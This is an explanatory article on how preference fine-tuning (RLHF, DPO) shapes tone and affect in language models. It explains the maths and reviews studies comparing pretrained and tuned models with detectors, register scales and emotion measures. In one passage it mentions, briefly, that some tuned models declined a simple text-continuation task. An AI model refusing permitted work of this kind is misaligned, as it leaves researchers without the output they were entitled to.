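# Whether preference fine-tuning closes gaps in tone and affect in language models

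## How a language model comes to have a tone

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. The text has a tone even if nobody designed one. Developers shape that tone mainly after the model has learned to predict text. One method, preference fine-tuning, trains the model on judgements of which of two or more replies is better. People often credit this step with teaching an already fluent model to respond gently to grief and gladly to good news. The claim is hard to assess because a reply can become warmer without suiting its reader any better.

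Suppose a user writes, "My father died on Tuesday. I'm supposed to speak at the funeral and I can't get past the first line." The following replies are invented examples. A fluent but cheerful reply might be, "What a great chance to celebrate his life! Open with a fun story, keep it under five minutes, and you'll do amazing!" A uniformly warm reply might be, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are completely valid, and I'm here for you every step of the way." A reply fitted to the message might be, "I'm sorry about your father. The first line can be very plain: your name, and that he was your dad. What did he do that everyone in the room will recognise? We could start from that."

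Tone is the attitude toward the reader and the subject that a text conveys, such as warm, formal or blunt. Affect is the emotion that a text expresses, whether or not the model feels anything. Researchers often place affect on two scales. Valence is how pleasant an emotional state is, and arousal is how activated it is. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026) runs both scales from −1 to +1. The cheerful reply is high on both, the fitted reply has slightly negative valence and low arousal, and an angry complaint would have negative valence and high arousal.

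Attunement means varying tone and affect to suit the reader's circumstances. Judging it takes more than one reply. The uniformly warm reply looks acceptable as a response to a bereavement, although it ignores the speech, and its weakness becomes plain only when the model gives nearly the same reply to a user who has lost a suitcase or passed an exam. Surface style covers features such as length, stock phrases, formatting and general warmth, which can change without the model responding any better to the situation. If training replaced the cheerful reply with the uniformly warm one, most readers would prefer the result and an automatic measure of sentiment would show a large shift, but the model might still answer everyone alike.

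### What each stage of training can teach

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of books, news, code and web discussion. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires modeling the people behind it, so a model continuing a forum thread has to simulate the participants' goals, writing styles and dispositions. On this account, a pretrained model can write in many tones, and the preceding text determines which one it uses. Given only the message about the funeral, it might continue in the user's own voice or produce a stranger's flippant comment. A reply in the wrong tone at this stage may therefore come from a wrong guess about the kind of document, so it is weak evidence that the model cannot write gently.

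A prompt can make a pretrained language model behave like a helpful assistant without any change to its parameters. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) showed this in models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a prompt of 14 fictional conversations that totalled about 4,600 words. The models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations contained a refusal. The group's definition of helpfulness covered tone, since it included "appropriate levels of sensitivity, insight, and discretion". They doubted that prompting would go much further, because a prompt may only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training text.

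Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Marks and colleagues regard it as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can simulate. As evidence, they cite Claude models' expressions of distress at repeated harmful requests and joy at solving a hard bug. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage either, so they infer that such affect comes from the human characters in the pretraining text. Outsiders cannot check this account of Claude's training, and Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how completely their view explains an assistant's behaviour.

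Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example replies. SFT can teach the format of a conversation and a default register, but the model also picks up whatever else the examples have in common. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model on 1,150 calm replies to make it express less frustration. One set of examples failed to reduce the frustration, and another set, longer and wordier, increased it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to write longer replies, which left more room for emotional expression. Imitation also doesn't directly show the model that a reply is wrong. The cheerful answer to the funeral message becomes less likely only because other answers become more likely.

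In preference fine-tuning, a person or another model compares replies to the same message, and training favours the preferred reply. Askell and colleagues tested the effect of such comparisons by measuring how accurately models picked the better of several answers. Models trained on preferences did much better than models trained by imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarisation, and about as well on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. Tone seems closer to the first kind of task, but the test measured how well models recognise good answers, and a model that can recognise a kind reply may not write one.

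A comparison also carries less information than it seems to. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. If an annotator sees only the cheerful and the uniformly warm replies to the funeral message, they will choose the warm one, and nothing in the record will show that a fitted reply was possible. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a reply, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a bare choice before training, and the annotators' reasons are lost too. Developers also often collect comparisons on the outputs of a model that has already been through SFT, so annotators choose among tones the model already produces.

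Some developers use post-training specifically to shape a model's manner. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, describes this as applying ordinary post-training methods to a model's traits, values and language, including filtering phrases such as "Certainly" out of the training data. It also calls the practice largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so published experiments may differ considerably from what gives commercial assistants their tone.

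### From a judgement to a change in the model

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every reply a score, the reward, and makes the probability of one reply beating another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the user's message, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two replies, ≻ means "beats", *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of reply *y* to message *x*, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the fitted reply has a reward of 2 and the uniformly warm one a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that the fitted reply wins 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the prediction depends only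 on the gap.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Sympathy, accuracy and length all end up in one number, along with any bias in the judgements. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

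Here 𝔼 is an average, *D* is the collection of messages used in training, π is the model being trained, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it answers *x* with *y*. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. It is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)] over replies that π generates. The positive number β sets the weight given to this difference, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

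Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this method to tone in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, before chat assistants were common. They started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on books. Labellers read a short excerpt, saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers tuned the model on 5,000 of these choices, and labellers then preferred its continuations to the original model's for 88% of test excerpts. The same pool of labellers provided the training data and judged the results, a practice the researchers called perilous.

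Samples from Ziegler and colleagues illustrate the 88% figure. In one excerpt, characters who have been thinking about terrified villagers walk up to the counter of a police station. All three printed continuations from the tuned model include a smiling policeman, while none of the three from the original model does. Training produced the tone the labellers had asked for, regardless of the scene. The labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the model move further from its starting point, reward rose and the writing became less natural.

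The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives step by step:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

π* is the best possible model under the objective, and *Z*(*x*) is a constant for each message that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal tuned model thus takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two replies by about 2.7; with β = 0.1, by about 22,000. A reply to which the reference model gave almost no probability needs a very large reward to become common. In principle, then, preference fine-tuning redistributes weight among replies that the starting model could already write. Practice falls short of the ideal: Ziegler and colleagues found their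 tuned model well below the best attainable reward after two million training samples.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for *r* expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. When that expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, *Z*(*x*) cancels, because both replies answer the same message. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training reduces:

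$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

*D* is now a collection of messages, each with a chosen reply *y*_c and a rejected reply *y*_r, and the logarithms are natural. The term in the inner square brackets is the log-ratio margin, which measures how much more the new model has moved toward the chosen reply than toward the rejected one, relative to the reference. Training starts with a margin of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the margin on one pair reaches 5 and β = 0.1, their product is 0.5, the probability is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard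 default for β, and Kim and Khalid use the same value.

If the log-probability of the chosen reply rises by 2 and that of the rejected reply falls by 3, the margin is 5. The margin and the loss are the same if the chosen reply falls by 1 and the rejected one by 6. Lambert describes this second pattern as a known weakness of DPO, because both replies become less likely and the probability they lose may go to text that appears in neither. A falling loss on pairs of cheerful and fitted replies therefore does not establish that the model now writes fitted ones.

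A model's tone depends heavily on where its preference pairs come from, and many pairs no longer come from people. Lambert reports that most popular DPO datasets rely on a strong model to judge the outputs of others. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers skipped even that comparison. They took the chosen replies from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Training then rewards the larger model's tone wherever it consistently differs from the smaller model's, although nobody judged which tone was better.

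### Two meanings of the gap

Saying that training "closes a gap" in tone assumes a target, and researchers use at least two, one of which is the way people write. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) measured distance from that target by giving models the first 500 words of human texts. They then compared the models' continuations with the human ones on established scales of style, such as how narrative or personally involved a passage is. In English, pretrained models often came closer to the human originals than instruction-tuned models, the released models that post-training has prepared to answer requests. The comparison was not quite even, because the instruction-tuned models needed an added instruction to continue the text at all, but the results don't support the idea that post-training makes prose more like ordinary human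 prose.

The other target is what a particular reader needs. People do not reliably meet this target. Strangers sometimes answer news of a death with awkward jokes or advice about probate, and a model that matched human writing perfectly would do so just as often. A patient, specific reply to the funeral message might be better, even if it is not typical of what people post online. Post-training could therefore move a model further from human writing while bringing it closer to what readers need, so a study of one cannot settle the question about the other. Style scales are suited to measuring the distance from human writing, but measuring how well a model meets readers' needs requires judging whether its replies fit the messages they answer, across many different messages.

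### The starting point of a comparison

Before-and-after comparisons also depend on the starting model, and papers use "base model" for different starting points. Marks and colleagues use the term for a model that has only been through pretraining. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls the model after SFT the "base reference policy". Kim and Khalid's "base model" is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a released assistant. Their finding that the gain, the slope of measured affect against requested affect, stays far below 1 therefore describes further preference training on a model already tuned to answer requests. Milička and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode is not a true base model because it had undergone RLHF, but later label it the base model when comparing it with its chat version.

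A recent language model may have picked up an assistant's manner before any post-training because, as Milička and colleagues note, its pretraining data may include web text that other language models wrote. They therefore treat davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively uncontaminated.

To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers have to compare the same model immediately before and after that stage, using the same prompts and settings. Comparing a pretrained model with its released chat version also captures the effects of all other training in between, including supervised fine-tuning and any other reinforcement learning. Comparing products from two companies adds differences in data and model size.

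*StageWell* (2026), a study of Chinese emotional-support dialogues, has the right design for separating the effect of DPO from that of SFT, because it trained each of four models with SFT and then applied DPO to the resulting version. But its summary of word-overlap scores against expert replies compares the DPO versions with the original models, so the average improvement of 0.048 includes whatever SFT contributed.

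*ArcANE* (2026) reports the narrower comparison, for models that play fictional characters. Over 1,750 test prompts, the DPO version scored higher than the SFT version on 940 and lower on 702. In an example that bears on attunement, the SFT model playing Don Quixote repeated the same knightly formula through every phase of his story, whereas the DPO model dropped it once he repented and turned toward his family. The gain was uneven, and DPO worsened the portrayal of Hagrid, the gamekeeper in the Harry Potter novels. Even this design cannot separate the effect of the DPO stage from that of its data. To show that the comparisons between replies mattered, a study would also need a control model that received further SFT on the chosen replies alone.

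Few models can be tested this way, because developers seldom release the version from just before the preference stage. *Not X, but When* (2026), which traced a stock construction in Mandarin prose, used 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from five families of open models. All five families included a pretrained and an SFT version, but only two included a DPO version. The construction was also much rarer in these checkpoints, appearing at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 2.38 to 8.68 times in commercial models. Open models may therefore lack the habit that a stage-by-stage study is meant to explain.

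When a model's intermediate versions are available, they can show that a trait that might otherwise be attributed to post-training arose earlier. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how people and eight language models rated imagined emotional situations on scales such as pleasantness and effort. The models separated one emotion from another more sharply than people did. The researchers then examined six checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that the sharp separation was already present after mid-training, a phase between the main pretraining and post-training. The different kinds of post-training did not change it.

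## Whether pretrained models lack tone

Arguments for preference fine-tuning often start from the premise that a model trained only to predict text writes fluently but with the wrong feeling. Researchers can test part of this premise by having pretrained and instruction-tuned models answer or continue texts that people have already answered or continued, then comparing the models' writing with what the people wrote.

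### Replies on social media

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, wrote one-sentence replies imitating particular users. Each prompt contained a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. The human sample contained 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 Bluesky profiles. Each Bluesky profile represented a cluster of similar accounts.

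Four of the nine models had no instruction tuning: Mistral 7B, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The other five were post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

In a Turing test, a person usually tries to tell a machine's text from a human's. Pagan and colleagues replaced the person with a classifier because people tend to overlook small linguistic and emotional cues. They trained BERT, a small language model often adapted to classify text, on equal numbers of human and machine replies, then tested it on replies it had not seen. Its accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform, compared with 50% for guessing.

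The models without instruction tuning were the hardest to detect, which is evidence against the idea that post-training repairs a conspicuous fault of tone. If it did, the tuned models' replies should have been harder to tell from people's. Pagan and colleagues suggest that post-training instead introduces stylistic regularities. A classifier can use any habit that recurs across thousands of replies, including stock courtesies, so the tuned models may have been easy to detect because their replies were alike, even where the emotion in them was appropriate.

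Only one of these comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is between a pretrained model and its own tuned version. The two Mistral models come from different releases, and Apertus and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had no tuned counterpart in the study. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pretrained models and their own post-trained versions write continuations of similar length from 500 openings of human essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the pretrained ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

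The group also measured how much of each continuation appeared word for word in a large collection of text, most of it written before 2023. For every word, they found the longest matching string that began there, then averaged the lengths. In news articles, the average was 11.7 words for the human continuations, 7.8 for the pretrained models and 5.3 for the tuned ones, and the order was the same in the other four genres. The human figure is probably too high because the collection draws on some of the same sources as the test texts, but this does not affect the comparison between pretrained and tuned models.

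### Affect as a persistent marker

Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. The written descriptions of users barely helped. Fine-tuning on human replies had mixed effects and made some models, particularly pretrained ones, easier to detect. Finally, each model wrote 20 candidate replies, and the researchers kept the one that a second classifier rated most likely to pass as human. Detection accuracy was then still 70 to 80%.

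Affective language was the most persistent marker of machine authorship. The second classifier used interpretable features, such as word count, emoji, and automatic scores for sentiment and toxicity. Toxicity was among its most useful features on all three platforms. On X and Reddit, toxicity became more important once better prompts had reduced the differences in hashtags and emoji. Because importance is relative to the other features, the emotional difference may have stayed the same while the others shrank.

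To examine subject matter and emotion together, the researchers used Empath, a tool that counts words in 194 categories such as affection, optimism, aggression and politics. All nine models differed from people on many of these categories, and positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the most frequent differences. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models to detect but differed from people on more categories than most of the others, so a model that is hard to detect does not necessarily match human affect.

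An invented example shows how a model can do well on detection and badly on word categories. Suppose 30% of people's replies contain a word of positive emotion, but only 20% of the model's do. With 5,000 replies on each side, the gap is more than eleven times its standard error, so a statistical test would find it. But the gap is little help in judging a single reply. A rule that calls a reply human if it contains such a word, and machine-written otherwise, would be right for 30% of the human replies and 80% of the model's, or 55% overall. Each of the model's replies could look like something a person might post, even though the whole collection contained words of positive emotion too rarely.

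The example also shows why a count of differing categories may exaggerate the problem. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared 11,000 human tweets with as many machine-written ones. Even tiny differences were statistically significant, so the paper reported the size of each difference instead. Pagan and colleagues' counts show that the pretrained models differed from people in many emotional categories, but not whether the differences were large enough for a reader to notice.

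Better prompting and fine-tuning reduced the number of categories in which models differed from people, most of all on X. There, only the DeepSeek model, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus still differed significantly in their best set-ups, and two of these three are pretrained. So on this measure, several tuned models ended up closer to people than some pretrained ones, although the tuned models' best set-ups often included further training on human replies.

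The candidate that seemed most human was also seldom the one closest in meaning to the person's real reply. With 20 candidates to choose from, the two matched about 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Sounding natural is therefore weak evidence that a reply's content is suitable.

### Register in longer texts

A one-sentence reply gives a model little room to establish a manner of writing. The benchmark by Milička and colleagues tests longer passages and measures register, the way language varies with its situation and purpose, as between a news report and a private letter. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the two collections of machine-written text that the benchmark uses. AI Brown starts from 500 samples of contemporary British English across many genres, and AI Koditex starts from 676 Czech samples. Each sample is split into an opening,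 which the model continues, and the rest of the human-written text.

The English scores come from a scheme that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. It counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns, and groups those that tend to occur together into six dimensions.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, interactive | Informational |
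| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Tightly integrated |

People change register within a text too, so the benchmark compares a model's departure from the human continuation with the differences between the two human parts. For dimension *d*, the score is

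$$b_d = \frac{\overline{v_{\text{human},2} - v_{\text{model}}}}{\mathrm{SE}(v_{\text{human},2} - v_{\text{human},1})}$$

Here *v* is a text's position on the dimension, the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second parts of the human text, the bar is an average over all samples, and SE is the standard error of the difference between the human parts. If the human continuations score 5 points higher than the model's on average and the standard error is 0.5, then *b* is 10. The overall score is the length of the vector of these values, √(*b*₁² + … + *b*₆²), so a model with a *b* of 10 on all six dimensions would have an overall score of about 24.5.

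The pretrained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts in English. Its overall distance from them was comparable to the shift between the first and second parts of the human samples. The older pretrained model davinci-002 also did well, especially on dimension 3, where most models moved strongly toward explicit reference, spelling out people, times and places that a human writer would have left to the context. Davinci-002's texts shifted significantly on dimensions 1, 2 and 4, but the shifts were fairly regular across genres.

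The earlier study *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, as summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), reached a similar result with 66 of Biber's features. Pretrained Llama models imitated 500-word stretches of human text better than their instruction-tuned versions did. The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the memory", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Writers tend to use both words to state a feeling rather than convey it through events, so overusing them affects tone as well as vocabulary.

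An average can hide a failure that matters more for attunement. A model that wrote every text in the same middling register might match the human average exactly without adapting to anything. Milička and colleagues therefore also plotted individual texts. Some continuations from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 clustered at about −30 on dimension 1 and 7.5 on dimension 4, regardless of where the pretrained model's continuations of the same samples fell. The tuned model had continued very different openings in the same informational and persuasive manner. This happened only with some texts, and the researchers describe it as a complete failure on those.

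Stock phrases are distributed across sources in a similar way. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in the human corpus it is based on. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* traces the phrase mainly to instruction-tuned models from several companies, while pretrained models rarely or never used it. The researchers suspect that developers train on one another's outputs, which would spread such phrases from one model to another.

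In one sample, taken from a memoir, the writer recalls using "hope" as an apology in advance whenever she doubted she could deliver. Llama 3.1 continued in the same wary voice: "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line." GPT-4.5 wrote of "soul-sustaining" hope that was "brave, grounding, life-giving". The example shows that a tuned model can replace a writer's hesitant tone with an uplifting one when instructed to keep the style. The researchers chose it to illustrate their scores, so it does not show how often this happens.

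Even so, register differs from affect. "I think you're wonderful" and "I think you're repulsive" have the same grammar and nearly the same profile on Biber's dimensions, although one is affectionate and the other cruel. A model could copy the register of a condolence letter perfectly and still produce something callous. The benchmark therefore supports only the claim that pretrained models can follow many kinds of English writing. Testing whether their output conveys the right emotion requires other measures, such as human ratings or sentiment classifiers.

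The claim is also limited to English. In Czech, davinci-002 wrote what the researchers compare to nonsense poetry, and neither version of Llama 3.1 gave usable continuations. Claude 3 Opus, a tuned model, did best in Czech, but its texts were about as far from the human texts as those of the worst models in English. Czech is measured on eight dimensions instead of six, which increases the distance somewhat but cannot explain a difference that large. A pretrained model that has seen too little text in a language may not write coherent prose at all, which makes its tone hardly worth measuring.

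### The difficulty of asking a pretrained model anything

A pretrained model's tone depends on the text before it, so a researcher who wants to test its response to the message about the father's funeral has to supply a setting. The continuation will probably be gentle if the message appears under an advice column's heading, but it may be cruel if the message appears in a thread full of insults. A single measurement of the model's response to grief therefore partly measures the effect of the researcher's prompt.

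A pretrained model also has no fixed reader. When it continues a memoir, it writes for the memoir's readers, and when it continues a thread, it may write for whoever posted last. An instruction-tuned model writes by default for the user who sent the request. This is why the tuned models needed a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the text, for AI Brown. Without one, they tended to analyse the opening, summarise it or answer questions in it instead of continuing it.

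Some tuned models began by addressing the researchers, with phrases such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation", and a few declined the task. The researchers removed these passages from the cleaned corpus but kept them in the raw data. Removing them is sensible for studying prose style, but they were the passages in which the models addressed their actual reader, so the cleaned corpus contains little evidence of how an assistant treats a user.

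The wording of a prompt can change a model's register considerably. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo once with a short instruction to continue the text and once with ChatGPT's long system prompt followed by a request to continue. The English texts written with the long prompt resembled the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than that of GPT-3.5-turbo with the short prompt. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so differences between pretrained and tuned models may come partly from the extra instructions that the tuned models received.

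Anand and colleagues faced the same problem and deliberately gave the two kinds of model different prompts. They argue that identical prompts would disadvantage one kind, because pretrained models handle chat instructions badly and tuned models respond to raw text with an assistant's pleasantries. The pretrained model received a short label, such as "The following is an opinion piece", followed by the opening of the human-written text. The tuned model received a request to write a piece on the topic, beginning with given words.

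As a check, they gave raw text prompts to both the pretrained and tuned models in three pairs. Detectors still flagged the tuned versions more often, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt format therefore explains part of the difference, possibly a large part for Qwen, but a substantial gap remained in all three pairs. However, raw prompts also made the tuned models write noticeably worse, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

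Sampling from pretrained models is also difficult. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, davinci-002 repeated sentences endlessly, and at 1 models tended to wander off topic. Anand and colleagues filtered out broken continuations from the pretrained models and had another model choose among the rest. Their results therefore describe the pretrained models' more coherent output, and a user who took the first continuation could have a worse experience.

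Examples in the prompt can give a pretrained model a stable role, as Askell and colleagues did with their 14 conversations. This tests what the model can write under guidance. It does not reveal a default tone, because a pretrained model has nothing comparable to an assistant's default. The claim that pretrained models "lack tone" confuses having no default tone with being unable to write in one. A model without a default could still write in a wide range of tones. What a model represents internally about emotion is a separate question.

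### Human writing and the needs of a reader

The detection and register studies measure how far model text is from ordinary human writing. On most of their English measures, pretrained models are closer to people than instruction-tuned models are. The main exception is emotional word categories, where all the models differ from people and the pretrained ones have no clear advantage. These results make it hard to argue that post-training gives models human affect they lacked before. If anything, post-training seems to narrow the range of manners a model adopts by default.

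None of these studies tested whether a reply met a reader's need, which is different from whether it resembled human writing. The difference matters even for Pagan and colleagues' strongest marker. People on a politics forum are sometimes abusive, so a model that answered them politely would be easier to detect. Its tone would be statistically less human but quite possibly better for the reader.

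Some evidence suggests that tuned models are more responsive to the text they are given. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 50 sets of continuations, and it preferred the tuned version to the pretrained one for relevance in 97% of comparisons and for fluency in 94%. On a five-point scale, the average advantage was 2.8 points for relevance and 1.7 for fluency. One of the researchers, who rated pairs without knowing which model had written them, found smaller advantages of 1.0 and 0.9 points. Part of the lead in relevance probably comes from extra information, because the tuned models' prompts named the topic or summarised the article, while the pretrained models were given only the opening.

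*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using conversation. It measured how close in meaning the responses of five pretrained models and their tuned versions were to the text they followed. All ten models stayed closer to that text than people did, and in every pair the tuned version stayed closer than the pretrained one. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded human similarity by 0.034 before tuning and 0.065 after, and Gemma 3 12B by 0.026 before and 0.074 after. Greater reuse of words does not explain the increase, because in three of the five pairs, including these two, the tuned model exceeded the human level of shared vocabulary by less than the pretrained model did.

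A reply that stays close to the other person's meaning could show attention, or it could merely restate their trouble, as when someone who cannot begin their father's eulogy is told that beginning a eulogy is hard. People often respond well by moving the conversation on, for instance by asking what the father was like. Researchers cannot use scores for similarity, relevance or fluency to distinguish a helpful reply from one that only restates the problem.

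The premise that pretrained models lack tone is therefore only partly true. In English, pretrained models can write in a wide range of registers, and some come close to the human texts they continue, though they reproduce the human mixture of emotions less well. They lack a dependable way of addressing the person who wrote the message. Post-training gives them an addressee and a default manner, but the comparisons so far do not show whether that manner suits different readers. These comparisons also cover older or smaller models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024, so the results may not apply to the pretrained stage of current assistants.

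These comparisons also don't separate supervised from preference fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues say their results cannot isolate the effects of instruction data, preference objectives, safety policies or formatting conventions. Supervised training alone can change style a great deal. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was already a tuned assistant, on 2,000 human tweets, and its excess of emoji almost disappeared. This training moved the model toward human style by imitation, without any judgement of which reply was better. The recognisable style of assistants could therefore owe as much to the example replies they were trained to imitate as to the preference fine-tuning that followed.

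## Measuring tone and affect in generated text

To find out whether a stage of training changed a model's tone, researchers have to score the text the model writes before and after that stage. They can count emotional words, run a trained classifier, or have people or another language model rate the text. Each method turns a reply into a number or a label, and most automatic methods do so without using the message the reply answers.

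### Word lists

A word list assigns words an emotional value or category in advance. VADER, which was designed for social media posts, combines the values of the words in a text, adjusts for cues such as negation and exclamation marks, and returns a score between −1 and +1. Pagan and colleagues used VADER for the sentiment scores in the second classifier they trained. Their other word list, Empath, scores the strength of each of its categories separately. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), an older dictionary from psychology, also has summary scores, including one called Tone. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) describes a high Tone score as a sign of cheerful, positive writing and a low one as a sign of sad, anxious or angry writing.

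These tools cost little to run, they give the same text the same score every time, and a researcher can see which words produced it. But they measure only the emotional associations of individual words. In the replies to the funeral message, a typical list would count "great", "celebrate", "fun" and "amazing" as positive and "sorry" as negative, so the cheerful reply would score much higher than the one that suited the message. The scores would be a reasonable measure of the replies' valence, but a higher score would not mean a better tone.

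A word list also doesn't show whose feeling a word describes. "You must have felt so alone and frightened" contains two negative words, but a frightened reader may find it the kindest sentence in the reply. Short texts are another problem. The tweets that Alsadhan collected from language models had a median length of 17 tokens, and a single emotional word makes up 6% of a 17-word text. Word counts are therefore better for comparing thousands of replies than for judging one.

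### Emotion classifiers

An emotion classifier learns from texts labeled with emotions such as "joy" or "anger" and then labels new texts. It processes whole sentences, so it can use phrasing that a word list misses. Its accuracy depends on how closely the new texts resemble its training texts.

Alsadhan tested whether emotion classifiers trained on human writing also work on machine writing. Six released models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten emotions, with instructions not to name the emotion. Alsadhan measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a classifier's labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. A classifier trained on human texts scored 0.77 on other human texts but only 0.18 on the models' tweets, where random guessing would score about 0.10. A classifier trained on the models' tweets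 scored 0.77 on machine text and 0.21 on human text.

Alsadhan concludes that language models signal emotion differently from people. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because the human writers were free to name their feelings. A classifier trained on both kinds of text reached 0.71 on human texts and 0.73 on the models' tweets, so one classifier can handle both if it is trained on both. If fine-tuning moves a model's style further from human writing, a before-and-after comparison that uses a classifier trained only on human text may show a change in emotion when only the classifier's accuracy has changed.

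Classifiers for empathy have a similar problem. *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots* compared a BERT-based empathy detector with a panel of experts, who rated three chatbots' answers to questions about jaw-joint disorders from 0 to 2. The detector gave a 0 to one answer that the panel had rated highly empathetic and to several that it had rated moderately empathetic. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so their ratings are an imperfect standard.

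### Valence and arousal as numbers

A valence–arousal regressor gives a text a numerical score for valence and another for arousal instead of a label, so it can separate mild disappointment from despair. Kim and Khalid trained theirs on EmoBank, a collection of English sentences with human ratings. In EmoBank, the headline "Canadian breakthrough offers hope on autism" has a valence of 0.44, and "Outdated baby food found on shelves" has a valence of −0.56.

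Kim and Khalid checked the regressor against human ratings with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

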